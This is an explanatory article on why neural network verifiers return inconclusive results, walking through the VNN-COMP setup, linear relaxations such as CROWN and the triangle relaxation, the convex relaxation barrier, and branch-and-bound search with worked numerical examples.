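# Why neural network verifiers return unknown verdicts

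## What a verifier is asked, and the ways it can fail to answer

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs someone has tried. An early and much reused example in verification is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose prototype used 45 small networks to advise whether the aircraft should turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, for instance that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

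A verifier run can end with a proof that the requirement holds or with an input that breaks it. Often it ends with neither, and the tool instead prints "unknown", reaches its time limit, or stops with an error. All three outcomes count as inconclusive results, whatever label the tool prints.

### The network and the question

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer first computes an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector v by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The most common activation in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with this activation computes

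v′ = ReLU(Wv + b),

and the last layer usually omits the activation and delivers the outputs directly. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image classifiers, is also an affine map, with a matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights across the image.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. If every ReLU's state were fixed, the network would be a single affine map and easy to verify. But over a set of inputs, many ReLUs can be in either state.

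In the latest edition of the field's yearly competition, an instance is defined as a network, a specification and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The specification consists of the allowed inputs and the condition the outputs must meet. In a typical case from one of the competition's benchmarks, the network is a convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The specification lets each number move up or down by at most 2/255, about two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and requires that the predicted class stay correct. The time limit is a few minutes, since the benchmark's six hours are spread over 60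 instances.

Nobody can settle this by testing images one by one. Even if the colour values were limited to whole steps, each of the 3,072 values would have up to five possible settings, giving up to 5 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 2,148 digits. The specification also allows all the fractional values in between.

The classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. The margin at an input x is the score of the correct class y minus the score of its best rival:

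m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), where k runs over the other classes.

If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and less for everything else, its margin is 0.5. Moving the pixels changes the margin, and the classification survives as long as the margin stays above zero. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, define robustness in this form: the network is robust at an image exactly when

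min m(x) > 0, where x runs over all allowed inputs.

So verification is a minimisation problem, but it is easier than finding the exact minimum because only the sign matters. A tool that proves a lower bound of 0.01 on the margin has proved the property, even if the true minimum is 0.4. Specifications that don't involve classes can also be expressed as margins. If a network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part and the prediction must stay between a and b, the margin is the smaller of (prediction − a) and (b − prediction).

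### Two verdicts with confusing names

A verifier can reach two conclusive verdicts. "Proved" means the condition holds for every allowed input. "Violated" means some allowed input breaks it, and the tool supplies that input as a counterexample.

The labels that tools print look reversed, because "sat" means violated and "unsat" means proved. Specifications are written in VNN-LIB, which takes its conventions from the input language of general-purpose logic solvers. A VNN-LIB file describes the failure, not the requirement. For the cat photograph, it describes an allowed image for which dog, ship or any other wrong class scores at least as high as cat. If such an image exists, the description is satisfiable and the tool prints "sat". If the tool proves that no such image exists, it prints "unsat".

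An "unsat" verdict also requires more trust in the tool than a "sat" verdict. Anyone can quickly check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no similar test for a proof that no counterexample exists, so a false "unsat" can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Why a correct tool sometimes returns nothing

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it decides every instance in its class, given unlimited time and memory. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce a typical promise of completeness from the developers of PyRAT, that the tool always reaches a true or false result on ReLU networks, given enough time. The promise does not extend to every network that PyRAT accepts, and any real run has limited time.

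Suppose a tool has shown that the margin in the cat example never falls below −0.3, and a thousand attempts to find a counterexample have failed. The true minimum could still be 0.2, so that the property holds, or −0.1, so that it doesn't. The tool can't soundly return "proved", because the property might be false, or "violated", because it has no counterexample. A complete tool will eventually settle the question if it keeps running, but if it reaches the time limit first, it must return "unknown", as an incomplete tool would.

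Some tools accept the risk of a wrong verdict. SobolBox, a small entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and prints "unsat" when the estimated range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The competition's scoring discourages this practice because a correct verdict earns 10 points, an inconclusive result earns none and an incorrect verdict loses 150. Guessing "unsat" therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time.

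Theory also predicts that verifiers will run out of time on some instances. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. NP-completeness is a much weaker obstacle than undecidability, which would mean that no algorithm could settle every instance, however long it ran.

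The question is decidable because a network with n ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns of active and inactive units, and for each pattern the question reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns, which is too many to enumerate. Ordinary instances involve a single pass through the network, but Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the question becomes undecidable when a network's output is fed back in as its next input with no limit on the number of rounds.

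These are worst-case results, and Katz and colleagues noted that performance in practice can be quite reasonable. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined whether the hard cases depend on exact weight values by analyzing networks with small random noise added to every weight. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The theorem does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

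### The competition and the main tools

Most of what we know about how verifiers compare comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, teams submit tools, and the organisers run everything on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, on networks ranging from ACAS Xu, with five inputs, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The following tools come up most often.

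- α,β-CROWN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and partners, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor (GPU) and splits whatever the bounds leave undecided. It won in both 2025 and 2026.
- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines bounds with the search method of logic solvers, which learn a new constraint from each dead end. It came fourth in 2026.
- PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, pushes zonotopes (convex sets symmetric about a centre) through the network layer by layer. It came third.
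- Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, and combines linear programming with case splits. It was not among the 2026 entrants.
- nnenum, from Stony Brook University, handles ReLU networks with star sets, a more flexible kind of convex set, and runs on ordinary processors. It came eleventh.
- NNV, from Vanderbilt University, also uses star sets and moves from coarse approximations to exact analysis. It came fifth.
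- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes on a GPU and splits both inputs and neurons. It came sixth.

A newcomer, Vibecheck, took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A developer at RWTH Aachen University kept another entrant, SuperSimple, minimal to find out how many instances can be solved without sophisticated methods. Its short pipeline makes it a good guide to the early stages of a run.

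### One run from start to finish

The run starts with two files. One holds the network in ONNX, a common exchange format that represents it as a graph of operators such as convolution, ReLU or softmax. The other holds the VNN-LIB specification. The tool translates both into its own representation, which requires a rule for every operator and every kind of constraint in the files. If a rule is missing, the run can end before any mathematical analysis begins. The version of Agate submitted in 2026, for example, could not handle operators whose output shape depends on the input, and its parser did not accept strict inequalities. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the specification language had no formal syntax and that developers implemented mutually incompatible variants of it.

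If the files load, the verifier usually searches for a counterexample next, because the search takes little compute and finding one ends the run. SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent. It starts from an allowed image, computes which small change to each pixel lowers the margin fastest, takes a step in that direction, returns any out-of-range pixel to its permitted range, and repeats. If the margin reaches zero or below, the verdict is "violated". A failed search does not prove that there are no counterexamples. One competition benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from this kind of search.

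The tool then tries to prove the property by computing a lower bound on the margin. It replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains all the network's true behaviours and some impossible ones, and finds the smallest margin in that set. A positive result proves the property, but a negative one may come from a real counterexample or only from the impossible behaviours added by the relaxation, so a loose bound can leave the result inconclusive. SuperSimple tries one relaxation, then an optimised version of it, and if neither gives a positive bound, it prints "unknown" and stops, even if most of the time limit remains.

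A complete tool then uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron, meaning a ReLU whose computed input bounds allow both negative and positive values, and splits the instance into two subproblems, one for each case. In each subproblem that ReLU is an affine function, so the bound usually improves. The tool then splits any subproblem that still lacks a positive bound. Some tools halve the range of an input instead, which works well when the network has few inputs. The property is proved once every subproblem has a positive bound.

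Each split can turn one open subproblem into two, so the tool can run out of memory or time before it resolves them all. A timeout at this stage often stems from the previous one, because a tighter first bound would have left the tool with less to split, or nothing. NNV follows a similar sequence, using successively less conservative approximations and, where possible, a final exact analysis, until it reaches a proof or a timeout.

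In the last stage, the verifier checks its result before reporting it. The definitions above assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose the search finds an image whose dog score is one ten-millionth higher than its cat score. Another program may add the same numbers in a different order and find the cat score higher by the same amount. A lower bound just above zero is also unreliable, because rounding error alone could make it positive.

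The competition's organisers rerun every submitted counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. Since 2026 they have used a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only within a tolerance of 10^-4. These still earn full points but do not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that using a fixed version makes the borderline cases reproducible but does not determine which answer is right in exact arithmetic.

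## Loose approximations: when the computed bound is too weak

When a relaxation is too loose, the lower bound on the margin can be negative even though the property holds, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to cause this failure. Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the margin be

m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.05.

The property is easy to check by hand. For x up to −0.1, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.05. Between −0.1 and 0.1, only the first ReLU is active, and the margin rises to 0.25. Beyond 0.1, both are active, the two copies of x cancel, and the margin stays at 0.25. The true minimum is therefore 0.05 and the property holds everywhere, but the standard bounding methods fail to prove it.

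### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. At an affine layer, it computes an output's lower bound from the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

In the example, x + 0.1 lies in [−0.9, 1.1], so the first ReLU outputs something in [0, 1.1]. The second has inputs in [−1.1, 0.9] and outputs in [0, 0.9]. The worst combination is 0 for the first and 0.9 for the second:

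0 − 0.9 + 0.05 = −0.85.

No input produces this combination, because the first ReLU outputs 0 only when x is at most −0.1 and the second outputs 0.9 only when x is 1. Intervals give the range of each quantity but not how the quantities vary together. Their advantage is speed, since computing them takes about as long as a couple of ordinary passes through the network.

### The triangle relaxation

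A better approximation ties each ReLU's output to its own input. Suppose an unstable ReLU has input z in [l, u], with l below zero and u above it, and call its output r. The triangle relaxation replaces the equation r = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold for any ReLU. The third is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle whose two lower edges are the true graph of the ReLU. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, where a set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l). This maximum error is 0.5 on the range [−1, 1] and 1 on [−2, 2]. A ReLU that is active or inactive throughout its range is affine there, so it needs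 no triangle.

All these constraints are linear, and so are the affine layers, so finding the smallest margin is now a linear program. In the example, the second ReLU enters with a minus sign, so the worst case puts it on its upper line and the first ReLU on its lower edges. The upper line of the second is 0.9(x − 0.1 + 1.1)/2, or 0.45(x + 1). The relaxed margin at x is then

max(0, x + 0.1) − 0.45(x + 1) + 0.05.

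This expression falls with slope −0.45 until x = −0.1 and then rises with slope 0.55, so its minimum is at x = −0.1, where it equals 0 − 0.405 + 0.05 = −0.355.

That is much better than −0.85 but still inconclusive. The error comes from the second ReLU. Its input at this point is −0.2, so its true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.405, which is eight times the margin the verifier has to prove.

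### Carrying the lines back to the input

Solving linear programs is slow on large networks, partly because the triangle for each hidden ReLU depends on a range [l, u], and computing a tight range takes two more linear programs per neuron. Most current tools use linear bound propagation instead. The best-known version is CROWN, published in 2018. DeepPoly, also widely used, works in much the same way.

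CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU with one line above it and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound r ≥ az, where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Every such slope is sound, because az never exceeds ReLU(z).

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the procedure step by step. It starts at the margin, which is an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Wherever an output has a positive coefficient, the method substitutes its lower line, and wherever the coefficient is negative, its upper line. The result is an affine function of that layer's inputs. Those inputs are affine functions of the previous layer's outputs, so the method multiplies through by the weights and repeats the substitution. It ends with a single affine function A·x + b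 that lies below the margin for every allowed input. If each input may move by at most ε from a central value c, the minimum of this function is

A·c + b − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

This last step doesn't require a solver. The same procedure computes the ranges of the hidden neurons by treating each one as if it were the output, so the total work grows with the square of the number of layers.

In the example, substituting a(x + 0.1) for the first ReLU and 0.45(x + 1) for the second gives

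m(x) ≥ (a − 0.45)x + 0.1a − 0.40.

The quality of the bound depends heavily on the slope:

| Slope a | Line below the margin | Its minimum on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45x − 0.40 | −0.85 |
| 0.45 | −0.355 | −0.355 |
| 0.55 | 0.10x − 0.345 | −0.445 |
| 1 | 0.55x − 0.30 | −0.85 |

CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line to keep it close to the ReLU over the computed range. For the range [−0.9, 1.1], the closer line has slope 1, and the bound on the margin is −0.85, no better than with intervals. Older methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ make the lower line parallel to the upper one. Here that line has slope 0.55 and gives a better bound, −0.445, even though it fits the ReLU less closely.

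Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced α-CROWN in *Fast and Complete*. It adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. In the example, it would settle on a slope of 0.45 and reach −0.355, the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues explain that when the hidden neurons' ranges stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. On deeper networks, α-CROWN can reach a tighter bound than the linear program, because the slopes in early layers also affect the ranges of later neurons. The linear program must keep those ranges fixed, because making them variables would make it nonlinear. The two-neuron example has only one hidden layer, and its ranges are already exact, so α-CROWN cannot improve on −0.355.

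### Where the tightness goes

The example fails only because the bounds treat its neurons separately. Since x + 0.1 is always larger than x − 0.1, and a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the first ReLU's output is never smaller than the second's:

ReLU(x + 0.1) ≥ ReLU(x − 0.1).

Adding this inequality gives m(x) ≥ 0.05, which is the exact minimum. Neither triangle implies the inequality, because each triangle constrains only one ReLU. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an even smaller example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. This expression is always zero, but separate triangles for the two ReLUs allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5.

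Treating neurons separately loosens the bounds more when the allowed inputs don't form a box. Most competition benchmarks limit the change to each pixel, which gives a box. Some specifications instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which gives a ball. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that factor is about 55. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) gives the example of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1. The largest true value is √2, about 1.41, but a method that replaces the disc with a square gives an upper bound of 2. SDP-CROWN instead keeps the ball as a joint constraint on a layer's neurons, and the paper proves that this can tighten the linear bounds by a factor of up to √n.

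Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a layer's inputs in too large a shape, from functional loss, which comes from fitting poor lines over that shape. For one ReLU layer over a box, α-CROWN's optimised lines have no functional loss, so better lines wouldn't tighten the bound. Their method also tracks how each weight matrix rotates and stretches the set of inputs.

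They tested a convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes of Euclidean length up to 0.3. The training had kept the network's sensitivity to its inputs low. α-CROWN certified none of the images and took eight seconds per image on average. The new relaxation took five seconds and certified 82.5%, so the property held on at least that share of the images even though α-CROWN could not prove it. Successful attacks showed that no method could certify more than 84%. Even a crude calculation that multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change certified 77%.

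Looseness also builds up from layer to layer. Suppose one affine layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂, and the next recovers x₁ as (s + d)/2 and x₂ as (s − d)/2. If x₁ and x₂ start in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for s, d and both recovered values. The intervals have doubled in width even though the recovered values equal the inputs. After ten such pairs of layers, they are 1,024 times as wide as at the start.

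Linear bound propagation avoids this particular loss because the coefficients cancel during substitution, but the errors from ReLUs remain. A loose range in one layer makes the triangles there larger, which loosens the ranges in the next layer. A range that is slightly too wide can also make an always-active ReLU look unstable, so the verifier uses a triangle where an exact line was available. Salman and colleagues warn that this repeated loosening can be a particular problem for very deep and recurrent networks.

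Outside ReLU networks, straight lines can fit the functions poorly. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. If its input can be anywhere in [−6, 6], the smallest convex set containing the curve allows outputs from about 0.34 to 0.66 at input 0, where the true output is 0.5. The approximation is even looser for products. For a and b in [−1, 1], the best convex approximation of ab allows any value from −1 to 1 at a = b = 0, where the true product is 0. Such products occur in the attention layers of transformers, which multiply pairs of computed quantities.

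Softmax combines several of these difficulties. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that sum to 1. With two scores in [−1, 1], each share can reach 0.88. Bounds computed separately for each share allow both to be 0.88 at once, for a total of 1.76.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had proposed many relaxed verifiers, each a little tighter or faster than the last. Salman and colleagues studied the limits of this approach and showed that the existing linear relaxation methods were all special cases of one scheme, which replaces each nonlinear layer with convex constraints over a box of input ranges. For ReLU networks, the best possible version uses the full triangle relaxation at every neuron and the tightest input ranges that this relaxation can provide.

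Some earlier verifiers used duality instead. A minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, called its dual, and every value the dual can take is a lower bound on the original minimum. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common functions, the dual of the exact network problem gives exactly the same bound as the best layer-wise relaxation. They call this shared limit a convex relaxation barrier.

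To test whether the barrier mattered in practice, they computed the best version directly, solving linear programs for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron and then for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

One set of results concerns the robust error of MNIST classifiers, the share of test images that a network either misclassifies or could misclassify after an allowed change. Attacks give a minimum for this number, and proofs give a maximum, since every image without a proof has to count as a possible error. The comparison also includes an exact method, mixed-integer programming, with an hour per image. These figures are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained in three ways:

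| Training | Allowed change per pixel | Exact method | Best triangle bound | Fast greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The first two rows give a range for the exact method because it ran out of time on some images. It still proved the ordinarily trained network robust on 86.52% of the images, compared with 73.59% for the best triangle bound. So on at least 12.9% of the test images, the property holds but no method within the scheme can prove it. For the adversarially trained network, the figure is at least 27%.

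In a second experiment, on ten images from each dataset, the team looked for the largest change at which each method could still certify the image. The smallest change that an attack needed was 1.5 to 5 times as large for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times as large for CIFAR-10. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which doesn't always find the smallest harmful change, so the comparison with the exact method is stronger evidence.

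The last row of the table is a partial exception to the barrier. When training rewarded a tight relaxation, the best triangle bound came within three percentage points of the true value. Salman and colleagues accept that future training methods might produce more such networks. How loose a bound is depends on the network as well as the verifier, so the same tool can do well on one benchmark and return mostly "unknown" on another of similar size.

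### Getting past the triangle

The barrier applied to a specific class of methods, and other methods soon got past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that still treats neurons one at a time. Its relaxation describes how a ReLU's output depends on all the separate values that add up to its total input z, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only z itself.

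One example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the sum is 0, so the output is 0. The triangle over the range [−2, 2] allows an output of 1 there, because a sum of 0 is the average of −2 and 2, whose outputs, 0 and 2, average to 1. But the point (1, −1) is a corner of the input square, so it isn't an average of other allowed points. The tighter relaxation includes the constraint that the output is at most x₂ + 1, which forces the output to 0 at this corner.

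Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that their relaxation is the tightest possible for one neuron with its inputs in a box, and that its advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Describing it fully may take exponentially many inequalities, but a verifier can find the one that a given point violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs, and add only that one. In tests on a standard set of networks, even the fast version of their method, which uses bound propagation, did better than the best possible triangle bound.

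This improvement does not tighten the bound in the two-neuron example. Each ReLU there depends only on the single input x, so the tighter relaxation reduces to the triangle and gives the same bound of −0.355. A tighter bound would need a constraint that relates the two neurons.

Multi-neuron relaxations tighten the bound by adding constraints on several neurons at once. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, give an example with two inputs in which DeepPoly computes a lower bound of −0.15 on the output. Adding constraints that link two of the ReLUs raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the property.

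Joint constraints take a lot of computation. In Shmuel and Katz's scheme, each of d neurons enters a joint constraint with coefficient −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients must be nonzero. That gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, and each needs its own optimisation. Shmuel and Katz therefore applied joint constraints only to two or three neurons that looked likely to matter. They picked these neurons with a rule adapted from those used to choose where to split.

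A test of joint constraints in Marabou changed only the first round of bounding, before the solver starts splitting. With a limit of 235 minutes per query, Marabou solved 202 of 344 queries with neuron-by-neuron bounds and 301 with selective joint constraints. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94, because computing them took too long. On one small network with products and a softmax, however, the neuron-by-neuron bounds solved 10 of 36 queries, the selective constraints 29, and the nearly complete set all 36, though at an average of 6,485 seconds instead of 54. Tighter bounds help a great deal where straight lines fit the function badly, but on most of the networks in this test, the time needed to compute the tightest ones caused timeouts on queries that might otherwise have been proved.

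### What layer-by-layer methods cannot do

With unlimited resources, a verifier could treat all the neurons in a layer jointly. Mao and colleagues proved that even this would not always give the exact minimum. A slight variation on the construction in their proof shows why.

Let x range over [−1, 1] and let the first hidden layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) straight to (1, 0), then turns and moves to (2, 1). Let the rest of the network compute the margin

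m = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5| − 0.5.

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), so this takes one more hidden layer. The margin never falls below 0.5 along the bent path, so the property holds.

A layer-by-layer convex method can pass only a convex set from the first hidden layer to the second. That set must contain (0, 0) and (2, 1), which the network produces, so it must also contain their midpoint (1, 0.5). The network never produces this midpoint, and the margin there is −0.5. Constraints on the second layer can't remove it, because they must be valid for every point in the set passed from the first layer. The lower bound is therefore at most −0.5, however many neurons the method treats together.

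The general theorem covers methods that use convex, linear constraints, each linking only neighbouring layers. For any input region that is a convex polytope (a flat-sided shape, such as a box) with more than one point, and for any size of error, there is a ReLU network on which even the best such method is wrong by at least that much. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens on trained networks, and it requires more than one hidden layer. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier result that joint constraints can be exact for any ReLU network with a single hidden layer, given enough resources. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that constraints on pairs of neurons are enough for exactness in some of these networks, where each neuron shares inputs with at most one other and the pair and the objective meet further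 conditions.

Constraints that span several layers don't remove the limit, even if a method can treat any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, such as 90%. Mao and colleagues take a network like the one above and insert layers that copy their input unchanged, until no joint constraint reaches from the part that makes the bend to the part that computes the margin. The added layers don't change the function, but they bring the error back. Only a method that treats all the layers jointly avoids this error. Similar results hold for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, and the team has formalised all its proofs in the proof checker Lean.

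One of the paper's two ways around the limit is to rewrite the network. For any ReLU network and input region, an equivalent network exists on which the best layer-by-layer method is exact. The proof adds a final block that clips the outputs to their true minimum and maximum, so building the new network requires the same numbers the verifier is meant to compute. Mao and colleagues say that this is not a practical algorithm. It does show that the way a network expresses a function affects how well a verifier can bound it.

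For the maximum of two numbers in [0, 1], written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A constraint that links the ReLU to x₂ gives the correct bound of 1. The triangle relaxation is not exact for any ReLU network that computes this function.

The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces. The best layer-by-layer method is exact if every piece stays convex as it passes through each layer. In the bent-path example, cutting the inputs at x = 0 leaves two straight segments, and the bound on each is exact. This is a form of branch and bound. In the worst case, the joint method needs no more pieces than a neuron-by-neuron method that splits until every ReLU is stable.

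The whole verification problem has an exact convex formulation, although Mao and colleagues conclude that their theorem essentially rules out complete verifiers built on convex relaxation alone. Their conclusion holds for methods that work on part of the network at a time. Brown and colleagues published the exact formulation in 2022, and Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *(DNN)^2*. It represents products of neuron values as entries of a matrix and restricts that matrix to a convex set. The formulation is still hard to solve, because even checking whether a matrix belongs to the set is NP-hard.

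Zhang and colleagues studied a relaxation, a looser version that is easier to solve. It was exact in all but two cases on small networks with random weights. Their faster method for solving it matched the true minimum in 95% of queries on networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. But a standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven neurons. It is also not known whether the relaxation stays tight on larger, trained networks.

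### Why a longer time limit changes nothing

A one-pass verifier such as SuperSimple computes one lower bound, or a fixed series of them, and stops. When such a tool reports −0.355 for the two-neuron example, that number is the exact minimum over the triangle relaxation, which contains a point with that margin. More time or a faster machine would therefore give the same bound on the same relaxation. The experiments of Salman and colleagues are the extreme case, because they used 22 years of processor time to find the best triangle bounds and still left images unproved.

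More time can raise the bound if the tool stopped before finishing its calculation. For example, α-CROWN may reach its step limit while its slopes are still improving, or a linear program may hit the time limit. But the bound can rise only as far as the best value that the relaxation allows, and if that value is negative, the result is still inconclusive. To get further, the tool has to change the relaxation by adding constraints or splitting the instance.

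This choice made a large difference in Chiu and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% of the images could be robust. α-CROWN certified 0.5% of the images in an average of 2.5 seconds. β-CROWN, which adds splitting to the same kind of bound, certified 12.5% and used most of its 150-second limit. The tighter relaxation certified 39.5% in about 25 seconds without splitting.

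## Branch and bound: running out of time or memory

When a relaxation is too loose, verifiers usually split the instance into smaller pieces. A relaxation over a smaller set of inputs admits fewer impossible behaviours, so a complete verifier can keep dividing an undecided instance until every piece has a positive lower bound. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and a run that needs too many exceeds its time limit or memory.

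### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. At the start, the list holds only the original instance, whose lower bound has come out negative. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an open subproblem and take it off the list.
2. Split it in two. A ReLU split picks an unstable ReLU with input z and adds the condition z ≥ 0 to one half and z ≤ 0 to the other. An input split halves the range of one input instead.
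3. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each half.
4. Discard any half with a positive bound.
5. In each remaining half, run the real network on the input where the relaxation reached its lowest margin. If the real margin there is zero or negative, stop and return "violated".
6. Put the remaining halves on the list. If the list is empty, stop and return "proved". If the time limit has passed, stop without a verdict. Otherwise go back to step 1.

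Each split divides a subproblem into two that together contain all of its inputs, so positive bounds on all the resulting subproblems prove the property for the whole instance. The subproblems form a tree with the original instance at its root, and those that need no further split are its leaves. A verifier can process many subproblems in one pass on a GPU. Xu and colleagues split 200 to 400 at a time.

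### Why the search ends on a ReLU network

Splitting a ReLU makes it affine in both subproblems, so no path down the tree has to split the same ReLU twice. With n unstable ReLUs, a path has at most n splits and the tree has at most 2^n leaves. The tree usually has far fewer leaves because the tighter bounds inside a subproblem can fix the signs of other ReLUs, so the search doesn't have to branch on them, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains.

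In a leaf at full depth, every ReLU has a fixed sign and the network is a single affine map. Each sign condition is then a linear inequality on the inputs, so linear programming can find the exact minimum of the margin. The leaf is proved if the minimum is positive; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If no input has that combination of signs, the linear program is infeasible, which shows that the leaf is empty.

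Xu and colleagues showed that this argument fails for verifiers that rely on linear bound propagation alone. After a split, plain bound propagation replaces the ReLU with zero or with its input, but it drops the sign condition itself. The two-neuron example from the previous section shows the consequence. There x ranges over [−1, 1] and the margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.05.

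Suppose the search has made ReLU(x + 0.1) inactive and ReLU(x − 0.1) active. This requires x to be at most −0.1 and at least 0.1, so the leaf contains no inputs. Bound propagation still computes the margin as 0.15 − x over the whole range of x and returns a lower bound of −0.85. Both signs are fixed, so the verifier has nothing left to split and cannot resolve the leaf.

Leaves that do contain inputs can fail in the same way. With ReLU(x + 0.1) active and ReLU(x − 0.1) inactive, x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The margin x + 0.15 is at least 0.05 there, but it falls to −0.85 over the whole range.

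Xu and colleagues proved that the search becomes complete again if linear programming detects the infeasible leaves. Linear programs are slow to solve, so their verifier uses them only when bound propagation stops making progress or the number of open subproblems passes their threshold of 12,000. A verifier without such a fallback can split every ReLU and still return "unknown", even on a network small enough to search in full.

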